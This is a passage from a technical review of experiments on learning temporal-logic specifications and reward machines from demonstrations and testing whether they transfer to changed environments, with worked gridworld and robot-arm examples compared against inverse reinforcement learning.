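# Experiments on transferring inferred temporal-logic specifications and reward machines to new environments

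## What is inferred, what is carried over and what changes

Specification inference methods learn a task from recordings of a person, robot or simulated expert performing it. They infer a logical description of what that agent was trying to achieve. The description is either a formula in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences) or a reward machine (a small automaton that tracks progress on the task). Inverse reinforcement learning, the better-known alternative, explains the same behaviour with a numerical reward function.

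Researchers who prefer logical specifications often argue that they transfer better to new environments. If someone moves the furniture or gives the robot a different motor, the description of the task should still be right, and nobody should have to demonstrate the task again. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, call yes-or-no specifications "easily transferable". Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, warn that a learned reward "may overfit to aspects of the training environment" and propose a logical abstraction that stays valid from one kitchen to the next. Both claims are arguments, and experiments are needed to test whether they hold in practice.

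### One task, written twice

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Those probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trace is the finite record of states and actions in one run, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as the set of traces that count as doing the task.

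Specifications written in terms of raw states are hard to transfer, because "the robot is in cell (4, 7)" means nothing in another building. Specifications therefore use atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "the robot is at the desk" that are true or false at each step. A labelling function maps each state to the propositions true in it, so a trace becomes a sequence of labels. (Some definitions label the step from one state to the next instead.) *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) states that a specification can be independent of states and actions only if the environment is assumed to come with a labelling function over a fixed set of propositions. The labels must also contain enough information to express the task. For example, a formula cannot forbid stepping on wet floor without a proposition for wet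 floor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve whatever information determines the reward and the end of the task.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from these propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and a few operators about time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977, and De Giacomo and Vardi gave the variant for finite traces in 2013. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, set out the operators in their current form:

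- X p ("next"): p holds at the following step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.

Take a robot in an office with this task: fetch the mug, then reach the desk, never touch the wet floor. With the propositions *mug*, *desk* and *wet*, the formula is

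F(mug ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬wet.

The nesting carries the order. At some step the robot is at the mug, and from that step onwards it eventually reaches the desk.

As a reward machine, the same task has four states: "no mug", "has mug", "done" and "failed". *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines such a machine as a finite set of states with an initial state, terminal states, a rule that maps the current machine state and the current labels to the next machine state, and a rule that fixes the reward. In the simple version, each transition has a number as its reward. The paper's running example, bringing coffee to an office without breaking the decorations, has the same structure as the mug task. The mug machine starts in "no mug" and moves to "has mug" when *mug* becomes true. From there, *desk* moves it to "done" with a reward of 1. The label *wet* moves it from "no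 mug" or "has mug" to "failed", and every transition except the one into "done" has a reward of 0.

Now suppose the robot starts at the desk, crosses a dry corridor, picks up the mug and comes back.

| Step | Location | True propositions | Machine state after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desk | desk | no mug | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | none | no mug | 0 |
| 3 | mug shelf | mug | has mug | 0 |
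| 4 | corridor | none | has mug | 0 |
| 5 | desk | desk | done | 1 |

The formula holds on this trace because *mug* is true at step 3, *desk* is true later, at step 5, and *wet* is never true. If the tile at step 4 had been wet, the G part would be false and the machine would have moved to "failed" at that step. The formula and the machine differ only after delivery. If the robot put the mug down and then moved onto a wet tile, it would violate the formula, but the machine would already have given the reward and stopped.

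Steps 1 and 5 have the same location but different rewards. A reward that depends on location alone cannot differ between them, so the machine state records whether the robot has been to the shelf. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore treat the pair of environment state and machine state as the state of a larger decision process, in which ordinary planning or reinforcement learning works unchanged.

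Inference goes from traces to a formula or machine. In the version that Fahim and colleagues start from, the learner has positive traces (desired behaviour) and negative traces (behaviour to avoid), and looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a set fraction of them. Many studies of demonstrations have only positive traces. A person usually supplies the labelling function, but *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the harder problem in which both the machine and the labels are unknown.

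### How a learned reward absorbs its environment

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually discounting rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. The claim that inferred rewards transfer is older than the same claim about inferred specifications and reward machines. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, as opposed to the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, a policy fitted to one building lists the turns to take there, while a reward function should capture the purpose of those turns.

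The difficulty is that the behaviour does not settle the reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already names this "degeneracy" as a key issue: a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy at all. More awkward are the rewards that look sensible and have facts about the source environment mixed into them. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this happens. Take the true reward r and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and form

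r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The extra terms cancel along any path except at its ends, so r̂ has the same optimal policy as r, and demonstrations from an optimal expert cannot tell the two apart. This is potential shaping. It is harmless as long as s′ really is where the robot ends up.

But many IRL methods fit a reward to states and actions, without s′, so the learned reward for going east from a tile depends on where that action led in the source environment. If γ = 0.9, Φ is 5 on the robot's tile and 10 on the tile to the east, and the true reward for the move is 0, then the fitted reward for going east is 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. If the new environment has a wall between the two tiles, the robot stays in place when it pushes east but still receives 4 for each push, for a discounted total of 40 over an endless run.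 If reaching the desk gives a reward of 10 only once, the robot gets more reward by pushing against the wall forever.

Fu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, a point moved through a small maze whose wall had shifted since the demonstrations. Agents trained on rewards fitted to states and actions followed the old path, which was now blocked. Only their own method, restricted to rewards on states, got the agent to the goal consistently. In the second, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130.3 on average over five runs, less than half the 315.5 of a policy trained on the true reward but well above the −58.8 of a policy copied from the intact ant.

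According to their theory, if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current state and the dynamics meet a technical condition, the learned reward is correct under all dynamics. The true reward in the mug task meets the first requirement only if the state records whether the robot is carrying the mug.

If two experts share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics, the reward can be recovered up to a harmless constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the dynamics must differ clearly when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. In their two-state counterexample, the actions barely affect where the agent goes in either source environment. The exact negative of the true reward therefore fits both experts nearly perfectly, but it fails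 badly in a third environment where the actions matter. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates next, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than their baselines for an equally transferable reward. A fair comparison in 2026 therefore tests a specification against an IRL method built for transfer, because a reward fitted to states and actions in a single environment is a weak baseline.

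### Littman's argument for naming the task

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) states the opposing view most clearly. It compares specifying behaviour to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. A good program works on every input, but reward functions, they argue, often need rewriting when the environment changes. In their view, a specification should state the task and let a planner work out how to achieve it.

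In their main example, the agent must reach the goal without ever entering a bad state, and it has a single choice between two actions. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ usually leads to the goal without passing through a bad state, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Since a₁ always fails the task and a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p, a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

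Try to get that choice from rewards. Let the goal pay 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let γ be 0.8. Measured from the first step after the choice, a₁ is worth 0.8 − r. Action a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a cost of r at every step for ever adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. So a₂ wins when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 makes a₂ the preferred action. At p = 0.3, the bracket is negative and no penalty works, because raising r lowers the return of a₂, which risks incurring the penalty forever, more than that of a₁, which incurs it once. Only a negative r, a bonus for hitting bad states, would make a₂ preferred. The LTL formula ¬bad U goal picks a₂ in both cases and needs no retuning.

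This argument is good, but narrower than it looks. The reward fails here because it has no memory. As Littman and colleagues explain, their formula succeeds because translating it adds a bit of internal state that records whether the agent has already met a bad state, so the penalty applies only to the first encounter. A reward function over that enlarged state would do equally well, and a reward machine is such a function. The example therefore counts against rewards on raw states, but it leaves open whether a learned reward with memory would transfer worse than a learned formula.

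This paper does not infer a specification either. It uses one handwritten formula (reach red without touching blue, then go on to green) and computes optimal paths for it in two 25-cell grids. In the second grid, the path goes around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight back through it to green, because the ban on blue ends at red. The same specification gives sensible behaviour in both layouts, but there is no baseline for comparison. The paper lists inferring such specifications from behaviour as future work.

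They also found a fault in LTL itself. For the task "stay in a good state for ever", an action that keeps the agent there with probability 1 is perfect, while one that does so with probability 0.9999 is worthless, and no finite number of trials can distinguish the two with certainty. Their remedy, geometric LTL (the GLTL of the title), gives each temporal operator a small chance of expiring at each step. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) later proved more generally that finite-horizon formulas are learnable with the standard guarantees on sample size and that infinite-horizon ones are not. The mug task with a deadline is finite-horizon, so it is learnable in this sense.

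Turning a formula into a training signal for a new environment is also difficult. Alur and colleagues proved that no general translation from LTL to discounted reward machines preserves optimal policies for all transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation that does, using long-run average reward. However, its reward machine depends on the environment's states and actions as well as the labels, so a new map needs a new machine even when the formula stays the same.

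An inferred formula can also include accidental features of its source environment. If the only corridor from the shelf to the desk runs past the printer, "mug, then printer, then desk" fits every demonstration as well as the true task does. If no demonstration came near a puddle, positive traces alone give little evidence of whether puddles are forbidden. A preference for short formulas removes the printer, but it also removes any rule against puddles unless the data require one. Inferred specifications are therefore ambiguous too, and only runs in changed environments can show whether this ambiguity does less damage than the one in IRL.

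### Kinds of change and kinds of carry-over

The source environment is where the learner inferred the specification, and the target environment is the changed one where someone uses it. The change can be of at least three kinds.

A change of layout moves walls, furniture or hazards but keeps the same kinds of things in the world. If the desk is now by the window, the mug formula stays the same, but the labelling function has to be updated. Whoever updates it gives the robot the desk's new location, so any success in the new layout is partly due to that person's work.

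A formula transfers less easily when the goals or objects change. If a second mug is added to the office, or a shelf replaces the desk, the propositions may no longer match the objects there. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORM* that a fixed set of propositions makes it harder to reuse a reward machine when the number of objects differs. For example, a machine that encodes "visit all yellow checkpoints" by naming each of two checkpoints has no transition for a third.

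In a change of dynamics, the map and labels stay the same but the actions have different effects, for example because the floor is slippery or a wheel drags. The formula is still the right test of success, but the best route may differ and the best achievable chance of success may be lower. Papers on IRL use "dynamics" more broadly, since moving a wall also changes the transition probabilities in a Markov decision process. In the terms used here, Fu and colleagues' maze is a layout change and their ant is a change of dynamics.

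Experiments also differ in what they transfer to the target. The strongest claim is for replanning, which transfers the whole specification and has a planner or reinforcement learner compute a new policy for it in the target without new demonstrations. A weaker form transfers only a formula template. Chou and colleagues split a formula into its logical structure and the parameters that define the region where each proposition holds, which makes it possible to keep the structure ("first this, then that, always avoiding the other") and refit the regions on data from the target. This still requires some new demonstrations, but fewer than learning the whole formula again. A warm start transfers the values or policies learned in the source, and learning in the target begins from those. The specification may help decide which values to reuse where, but a faster start is evidence about the values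 at least as much as about the formula.

All of these go by the name of transfer, and five questions sort them out in any given study.

1. What did the method infer? It may have found a whole formula, the order of a few known subgoals, the time bounds in a fixed template, or the transitions of a machine.
2. What did people supply by hand? The labelling function is the usual item. Others are the list of propositions, the template, the pool of candidate formulas and a model of the target environment.
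3. What changed between source and target? A new starting position and a new building are both changes of layout, and they are very different tests.
4. What did the authors compare the method with? A copied policy is a weak opponent when walls move. An IRL method designed for transfer is a strong one, and a policy computed from the true specification shows how much of the loss comes from inference.
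5. What did they measure? A formula that matches the true one, a high rate of task success in the target and a saving in training steps are separate results, and a method can have any one of them without the other two.

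## A recharging robot in a gridworld with lava and water

The claim that specifications are "easily transferable" comes from a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which has one small experiment. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. So the four colours are the atomic propositions, and the labelling function is the colouring of the map.

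The robot must reach a charger without touching lava, and if it gets wet it must dry off before recharging. The authors gave the robot the first requirement as a handwritten formula. The method had to infer the second from five demonstrations supplied by a human operator.

### Choosing among 930 formulas

The formulas in this paper look back over the trace instead of forward, using these operators:

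- H p ("historically"): p has held at every step so far.
- P p ("once"): p has held at some step so far.
- p S q ("since"): q has held at some step, and p has held at every step after the latest one.

A small grammar generates the candidates. Each one starts with H or P, followed by either a single condition or an "if … then" statement linking two conditions. A condition mentions one or two colours, possibly negated. The authors removed the trivially false formulas, which left 930. Some of these are rather odd, such as one that requires the robot to be wet before it enters lava.

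The method picked this formula:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

The formula requires that whenever the robot is on a charger and has been in water at some point, it has not been in water since it last touched a drying tile. Going from water to a drying tile to a charger satisfies the formula, but going from a drying tile to water to a charger violates it, because the robot enters the water after drying. This is the missing rule, "do not recharge while wet". The search took about 95 seconds.

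### How the posterior ranks formulas

The ranking compares the demonstrator with a robot that picks its actions at random. A formula is a good explanation if the demonstrator usually satisfies it and the random robot rarely does. "Reach a charger and stay dry on the way" can therefore be informative, while "move at least once" is uninformative because nearly any behaviour satisfies it.

To turn this into a probability, take a candidate formula φ. Let p be the rate at which the demonstrator satisfies it and q the rate at which random actions do. For a trace ξ, let w(ξ) be the product of the transition probabilities along it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume the maximum-entropy distribution over traces, which commits to nothing beyond the dynamics and the success rate p:

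Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Here φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The constant λ makes the success rate equal p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Since φ(ξ) has only two possible values, the exponential multiplies every successful trace by the same factor and leaves the failed ones alone. The successful traces together get probability p and the failed ones 1 − p. Within each group, the traces keep the proportions they would have under random actions. If R(ξ) is the probability that random actions produce ξ, then

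Pr(ξ | φ) = R(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and R(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Now suppose there are n independent demonstrations, of which N satisfy φ. Multiplying their probabilities gives a product of R terms, which is the same for every formula and drops out of any comparison. What remains is (p/q)^N · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n−N). The learner does not know p, so it uses the observed rate N/n. The logarithm of the remaining factor is then

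n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] = n · KL(p‖q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q.

One repair is necessary. The divergence is the same for a formula and its negation, so "touch lava" would score as high as "avoid lava". The authors therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions, and treat all formulas that pass this test as equally likely beforehand. The posterior, meaning the probability of a formula after the demonstrations, is then approximately

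Pr(φ | demonstrations) ∝ exp(n · KL(p‖q)) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

With five successful demonstrations, p is 1, the divergence is ln(1/q) and the score is (1/q)⁵. A formula that random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time scores 100,000, and one that it satisfies 50% of the time scores 32, a ratio of 5⁵ = 3,125. A good formula can still score well if one demonstration fails. If only four of the five satisfy the 10% formula, its score is 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910, still well above 32.

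Computing q is the slow step, averaging 0.4 seconds per formula, and the search skips it for most formulas. If one formula implies another, random actions cannot satisfy the stricter one more often, so the stricter one scores at least as high when both hold on the same demonstrations. The algorithm starts from "false", works towards weaker formulas, and computes q only when a formula holds on more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors. It needed 172 computations for the 930 candidates.

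This shortcut shows that the posterior is highest for the strictest formula that fits the demonstrations, which matters for transfer. In the office example, including the accidental printer stop raises a formula's posterior if random robots ever skip the printer, and so does adding a ban on puddles that no demonstration happened to touch. No bonus for short formulas offsets this. In the gridworld, the grammar limits the problem because it can express only short rules about four colours. With a richer grammar and five traces, the highest-scoring formula could easily be a description of the demonstrated route.

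The rate q also depends on the source environment. Suppose random behaviour reaches a charger 10% of the time, and adding chargers raises this to 50%. The score for five successful demonstrations of "reach a charger" then falls from 100,000 to 32, although neither the formula nor the success of the demonstrations has changed. On a map with no lava, random actions always satisfy "avoid lava", so the divergence is zero and the demonstrations give no reason to infer the rule. The choice of formula therefore depends on the map, even if the formula's meaning may not. However, the authors point out that the diagram of which formula implies which stays valid under new dynamics as long as the propositions are the same.

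### A learned reward that leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a separate example to argue against learned rewards. They removed the water and drying tiles from the map, which leaves the task "recharge and avoid lava". They then fitted a reward with maximum-entropy IRL, which assigns a weight to each feature of a state and adjusts the weights until the model's behaviour matches the demonstrations on average. The features were "red", "yellow" and "is wet". At a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximises the learned reward avoids the lava and recharges.

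They then removed the charger in the top left and kept the reward and discount factor. A safe path to another charger exists, but the path with the highest discounted reward now goes through lava.

An example with invented numbers, not the paper's, shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a charger and −1 for each step on lava. A charger reached after k steps is then worth 0.69^k/(1 − 0.69), or 0.69^k/0.31.

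| Route | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Charger 3 steps away, no lava | 0.69³/0.31 | 1.06 |
| Charger 4 steps away, lava at step 2 | 0.69⁴/0.31 − 0.69² | 0.26 |
| Charger 8 steps away, no lava | 0.69⁸/0.31 | 0.17 |

When the near charger is present, the robot goes to it and appears safe. Without that charger, the lava route scores 0.26 and the safe route 0.17, because the robot discounts future rewards so steeply that arriving four steps earlier outweighs the lava penalty.

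The authors note that a different discount factor can avoid the problem, but object that tuning it by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task. The invented example partly supports their objection. Lowering the discount factor to 0.65 or raising the lava penalty to 1.2 gives the safe route the higher return, but either change fails if the safe charger is one step further away.

However, a larger penalty would keep the robot out of lava on every map where its moves are deterministic. After a step on lava, all future charging is worth at most 0.69/0.31, or about 2.23 times the weight of that step, so any penalty above 2.23 is enough. A reward on tile colours can therefore express this task. But an optimal demonstrator behaves the same on the original map whether the penalty is 1 or 3, because the near charger is the best choice in both cases. This is the ambiguity of IRL again. The example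 by Littman and colleagues, in which the robot can slip and no penalty works, is a stronger argument against rewards without memory.

### One edited map and no trial of the formula

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine the inferred rule with the handwritten part and observe that some controllable paths satisfy both. A robot that optimises the combined specification must therefore perform both tasks, and they add that this holds "even under task changes" like the missing charger. This claim is the paper's only support for transfer. The paper doesn't report a plan computed from the formula on the edited map or a success rate there.

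One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found "strong theoretical grounding but weak experimental support" and complained that the paper did not show how an agent would behave when it optimised the learned specifications. Another called the problem toy-sized and worried that the result depended on a handmade candidate pool. The reviewers were reading an earlier draft, which had two pools of 127 formulas each, and two of the three raised their scores after the authors replied. The later version has the larger pool and more detail, but it still has no runs with the learned specification.

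A good reply is that a specification that includes H ¬red forbids lava on every map. A trace that touches lava fails, however short it is and however soon the robot recharges, so avoiding lava can't be traded for speed. We don't need an experiment to establish this guarantee, because it follows from the meaning of the formula, whereas the learned reward provides no such guarantee.

But the reply assumes that inference produces a correct formula, which is the question at issue. The authors wrote by hand the lava rule that would save the robot on the edited map. The inferred rule concerns water, and the lava example has no water, so no robot could break that rule there. The map edit that makes the learned reward fail therefore does not test the inferred formula. A proper test would infer the lava rule from demonstrations as well, then move the chargers, lava and water, and count how often a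 replanning robot succeeds.

The baseline was also weak. Its only memory was the "is wet" feature, which has no effect on a map without water. A reward that also recorded past contact with lava would have been a stronger baseline.

Even a correct formula may not be enough to choose a policy in the target environment. If every path to a charger crosses lava, all policies violate the formula equally, so it can't be used to identify the least bad one.

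### Three more methods in small worlds

None of the other early papers on inferring specifications from demonstrations in Markov decision processes reports replanning in a changed environment either. Kasenberg and Scheutz (*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2017) searched for LTL formulas with an evolutionary algorithm. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, 2019) corrected the posterior for environments where actions can go wrong. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, 2021) removed the fixed list of candidates.

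| Study | Domains | Demonstrations | What people fixed | What the method chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | a 2-state world and a 77-state cleaning world | three of 10 steps in each | propositions, dynamics, formulas of the form "always …" | an LTL formula |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | 8-by-8 grid with slips | six, one of them a failure | tile colours, dynamics, eight candidate specifications | the most likely of the eight |
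| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021 | 8-by-8 grid with wind | one or two | tile colours, dynamics and, in one experiment, the recharge and lava rules | a finite automaton |

#### Evolving formulas for a vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how badly a trace breaks a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of time steps, discounted over time, that one would have to delete for the formula to hold. For the formula "always clean", a trace that is dirty at three steps has a cost of 3 before discounting. The first criterion for choosing a formula again compares the demonstrations with random behaviour, and a good formula has a much lower cost on the demonstrations. The second criterion is length. The algorithm mutates and recombines formulas and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both criteria.

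In the smaller domain, SlimChance, the agent can try to reach a good state, but each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. The true formula is "always good", and the three demonstrations contain the good state just once. When the authors scored formulas on the states visited, the true formula survived in only 2 of 20 runs, and "always false" won the other 18. When they scored formulas on the actions taken, the true formula survived in all 20. The actions are better evidence because the demonstrator kept trying, whatever the outcome. The learner therefore needs to know the dynamics of the source environment to tell a sensible attempt at something unlikely from a pointless action.

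CleaningWorld has a battery-powered robot vacuum, a dock and a dirty room. The true formula, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), requires the robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search generated this formula, but no run returned it because "always eventually clean" was shorter and scored better. All 20 runs returned both "always eventually clean" and "always clean".

Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "always clean" may describe the behaviour better than the true formula, since it is simpler and produces identical traces. This is fair for the source environment but less reassuring for transfer, because formulas that agree in one environment can disagree in another. If the robot also had a mop, cleaning with it would meet the learned goal but violate the instruction to vacuum. Which formula transfers better depends on what the demonstrator wanted, which the traces do not show.

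A run on CleaningWorld with the action-based score took about nine hours, and the authors concede that IRL might easily recover a suitable reward in both domains, probably faster. They write that the inferred specifications can be applied to new problems, but they did not test this. For future work, they suggest a learner that alters the environment and asks for new demonstrations there, to distinguish formulas that can't be told apart in the first environment. In a follow-up, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz tested their approach against IRL.

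#### Allowing for bad luck

The posterior of the 2018 paper has a flaw when actions have uncertain outcomes. It gives extra weight to every successful trace, including those that succeed by luck, so it in effect treats the demonstrator as able to control chance outcomes. Suppose a risky action succeeds half the time and the model multiplies the weight of a successful trace by 9. Success then has a weight of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and failure has a weight of 0.5, so the model assigns a 90% chance of success to a demonstrator who takes the risky action, although the true chance is 50%.

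Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace this with the maximum causal entropy model, in which choices can depend on the past but not on future luck. It gives each history h a value V and each action a in that history a value Q:

Q(h, a) = the average of V over the possible next steps,

V(h) = ln Σₐ exp Q(h, a), and at the end of the trace V = θ if it satisfies φ and 0 if not,

ln π(a | h) = Q(h, a) − V(h).

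The number θ sets how reliably the demonstrator succeeds, and π(a | h) is the probability of choosing action a after history h. In the two-action example, with θ = ln 9, the safe action has value ln 9 and the risky one has half that, ln 3. The model therefore assigns a probability of 75% to choosing the safe action and 25% to choosing the risky one, without changing the risky action's 50% chance of success. However, the policy now depends on the whole history, so the direct calculation grows exponentially with the length of the trace. Most of the paper is about avoiding this growth with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that merges equivalent histories.

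The experiment returns to lava, water and chargers, with a time limit of 10 steps and a 1-in-32 chance of slipping left at each step. Five of the six demonstrations succeed. In the sixth, the robot keeps slipping and cannot dry off in time. The method does not know which one failed. The authors compared eight specifications built from "avoid lava", "eventually recharge" and "don't recharge while wet", with log-likelihoods relative to purely random behaviour:

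| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| no requirement | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The true task scores 12 log units above the runner-up, a factor of about 160,000. "Avoid lava" by itself explains the demonstrations far worse than no task at all, so a method that judged each rule alone and kept the good ones would have thrown out the lava rule.

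In a second test, the only evidence was one failed attempt to reach a charger and avoid lava. The causal model rated the true task more than three times as likely as either of its parts or random behaviour. The older model ranked the true task last by a narrow margin and rated all three specifications below random behaviour. The 2018 posterior can therefore be highest for the wrong formula just because the source environment is slippery, even before the formula is transferred to a new map.

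The paper mentions changed environments once, in a definition. An abstract description such as "avoid lava" corresponds to a different set of traces if the world or the dynamics change. This is correct as a claim about meaning, but the experiment uses only its source maps.

#### Searching without a list of candidates

Choosing among eight hand-picked specifications is much easier than an open-ended search. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) searches the infinite set of finite automata over the four colours. It alternates between proposing an automaton and identifying which step of the demonstration would be surprising if that automaton were the specification.

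Suppose the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge", and the demonstrator slips into water, makes a detour to a drying tile and then heads for the charger. The detour serves no purpose under this guess. DISS picks a direct path to the charger that would be likely under the guess and provisionally labels it a failure. It then samples a small automaton that agrees with the label. After a few rounds, "dry off before recharging" is the simplest way to account for the labels. The score adds the automaton's size to how surprising the demonstrations are under it, so an extra rule helps only if it reduces the surprise by more than it adds to the size. This gives DISS some protection against the bias towards strict formulas in the 2018 posterior.

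Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment in 2021. In one, DISS received a single incomplete demonstration and the handwritten rules about lava and recharging, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the other, it received two complete demonstrations and no rules. In both versions, DISS learned that the robot must dry off between water and charger, and it found more probable automata than two baselines. One baseline listed automata in order of size, and the other used the DISS search but picked the step to revise at random. DISS took six to nine minutes on each version.

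The learned automata still differ from the true one, mainly in which sequences they accept after the robot has visited a certain kind of tile. The authors attribute most of these differences to the map and the 15-step horizon, which make the sequences impossible to tell apart. They conclude that if two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in a workspace, demonstrations there cannot distinguish them without strong prior assumptions or other information. For example, a learner cannot infer that it should avoid lava from demonstrations in a workspace without any.

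This is in tension with the paper's opening argument that specifications have "workspace independent semantics". The semantics may well be independent of the workspace, but errors in the inferred specification depend on it, and they are concentrated in situations that cannot be told apart on the source map. Such an error may first have consequences on a new map.

Testing the winning specification on an edited grid would have taken little extra work, because both this method and the causal one already compute a policy for every candidate in order to score it. The authors could have run the same planner on the new grid and reported how often the true task succeeded.

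Later work has made progress on both problems. *L*LM* (2024) adds a natural-language description of the task to the demonstrations and labelled examples, and the description can supply a rule that no demonstration shows. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal constraints from demonstrations in four simulated tasks, including navigation, wiping a surface and putting a peg into a shallow hole. It then trains policies under those constraints in new environments, alongside policies trained on a learned reward, which none of the four early papers did.

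## Formulas learned across floor plans, on a robot arm and on a quadrotor

In 2020, Chou and colleagues inferred a formula from demonstrations on two floor plans and used it to plan a route on a third, a step the early gridworld papers left out. They also used continuous positions instead of coloured tiles, with experiments on a simulated seven-joint arm and a simulated quadrotor drone. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, repeated these experiments and added one with a physical arm.

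Chou and colleagues' learner sees only successful demonstrations, because asking someone to demonstrate a failure, such as dropping a fragile object, can be unsafe. The gridworld methods made up for the missing failures by comparing the demonstrator with a robot that acts at random, but Chou and colleagues use an efficient robot for the comparison. They assume that the demonstrator obeys an unknown formula and nearly minimises a quantity such as the distance travelled, as far as the formula allows. If the demonstrator takes a longer route than necessary, some rule in the formula must explain the extra distance.

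### Finding the regions from a bent path

The unknown formula has a logical structure and region parameters. The regions in the experiments are boxes, so the parameters are the positions of their sides.

To fit the boxes, the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for local optimality in problems with constraints. Suppose the robot must be inside a region at some point x of its path. Write the region as g(x, θ) ≤ 0, where θ stands for the region parameters. Leaving out the constraints that the learner already knows, the conditions at x are

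∇c + λ∇g = 0, λ ≥ 0, λg = 0 and g ≤ 0.

Here c is the cost and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. The Lagrange multiplier λ measures how strongly the side of the region constrains the path. The equation with the gradients means that a side blocks any small shift of the point that would lower the cost. The condition λg = 0 means that a side can constrain only a point that touches it.

In one of the toy problems, a robot travels from (−1, 1) to (3, 4) and must visit a box whose top is at height 2. It takes eight steps and must minimize the sum of their squared lengths. The straight route has a sum of 25/8 = 3.125 but misses the box. The best route that visits the box passes through (1, 2) and has a sum of 3.25. It consists of four steps of (0.5, 0.25) followed by four of (0.5, 0.5).

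At every other point on this route, the step in equals the step out, so moving the point saves nothing. At (1, 2), the vertical gradient is 2(0.25 − 0.5) = −0.5, so moving the point up would reduce the cost. An efficient demonstrator would move it up unless the top of the box were at exactly that height, in which case λ = 0.5 balances the equation. The horizontal gradient is zero, so we learn little from the path about the left and right sides, except that the box includes x = 1.

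The learner solves these conditions for all demonstrations together. If the demonstrations are imperfect, it looks for the regions that violate the conditions least.

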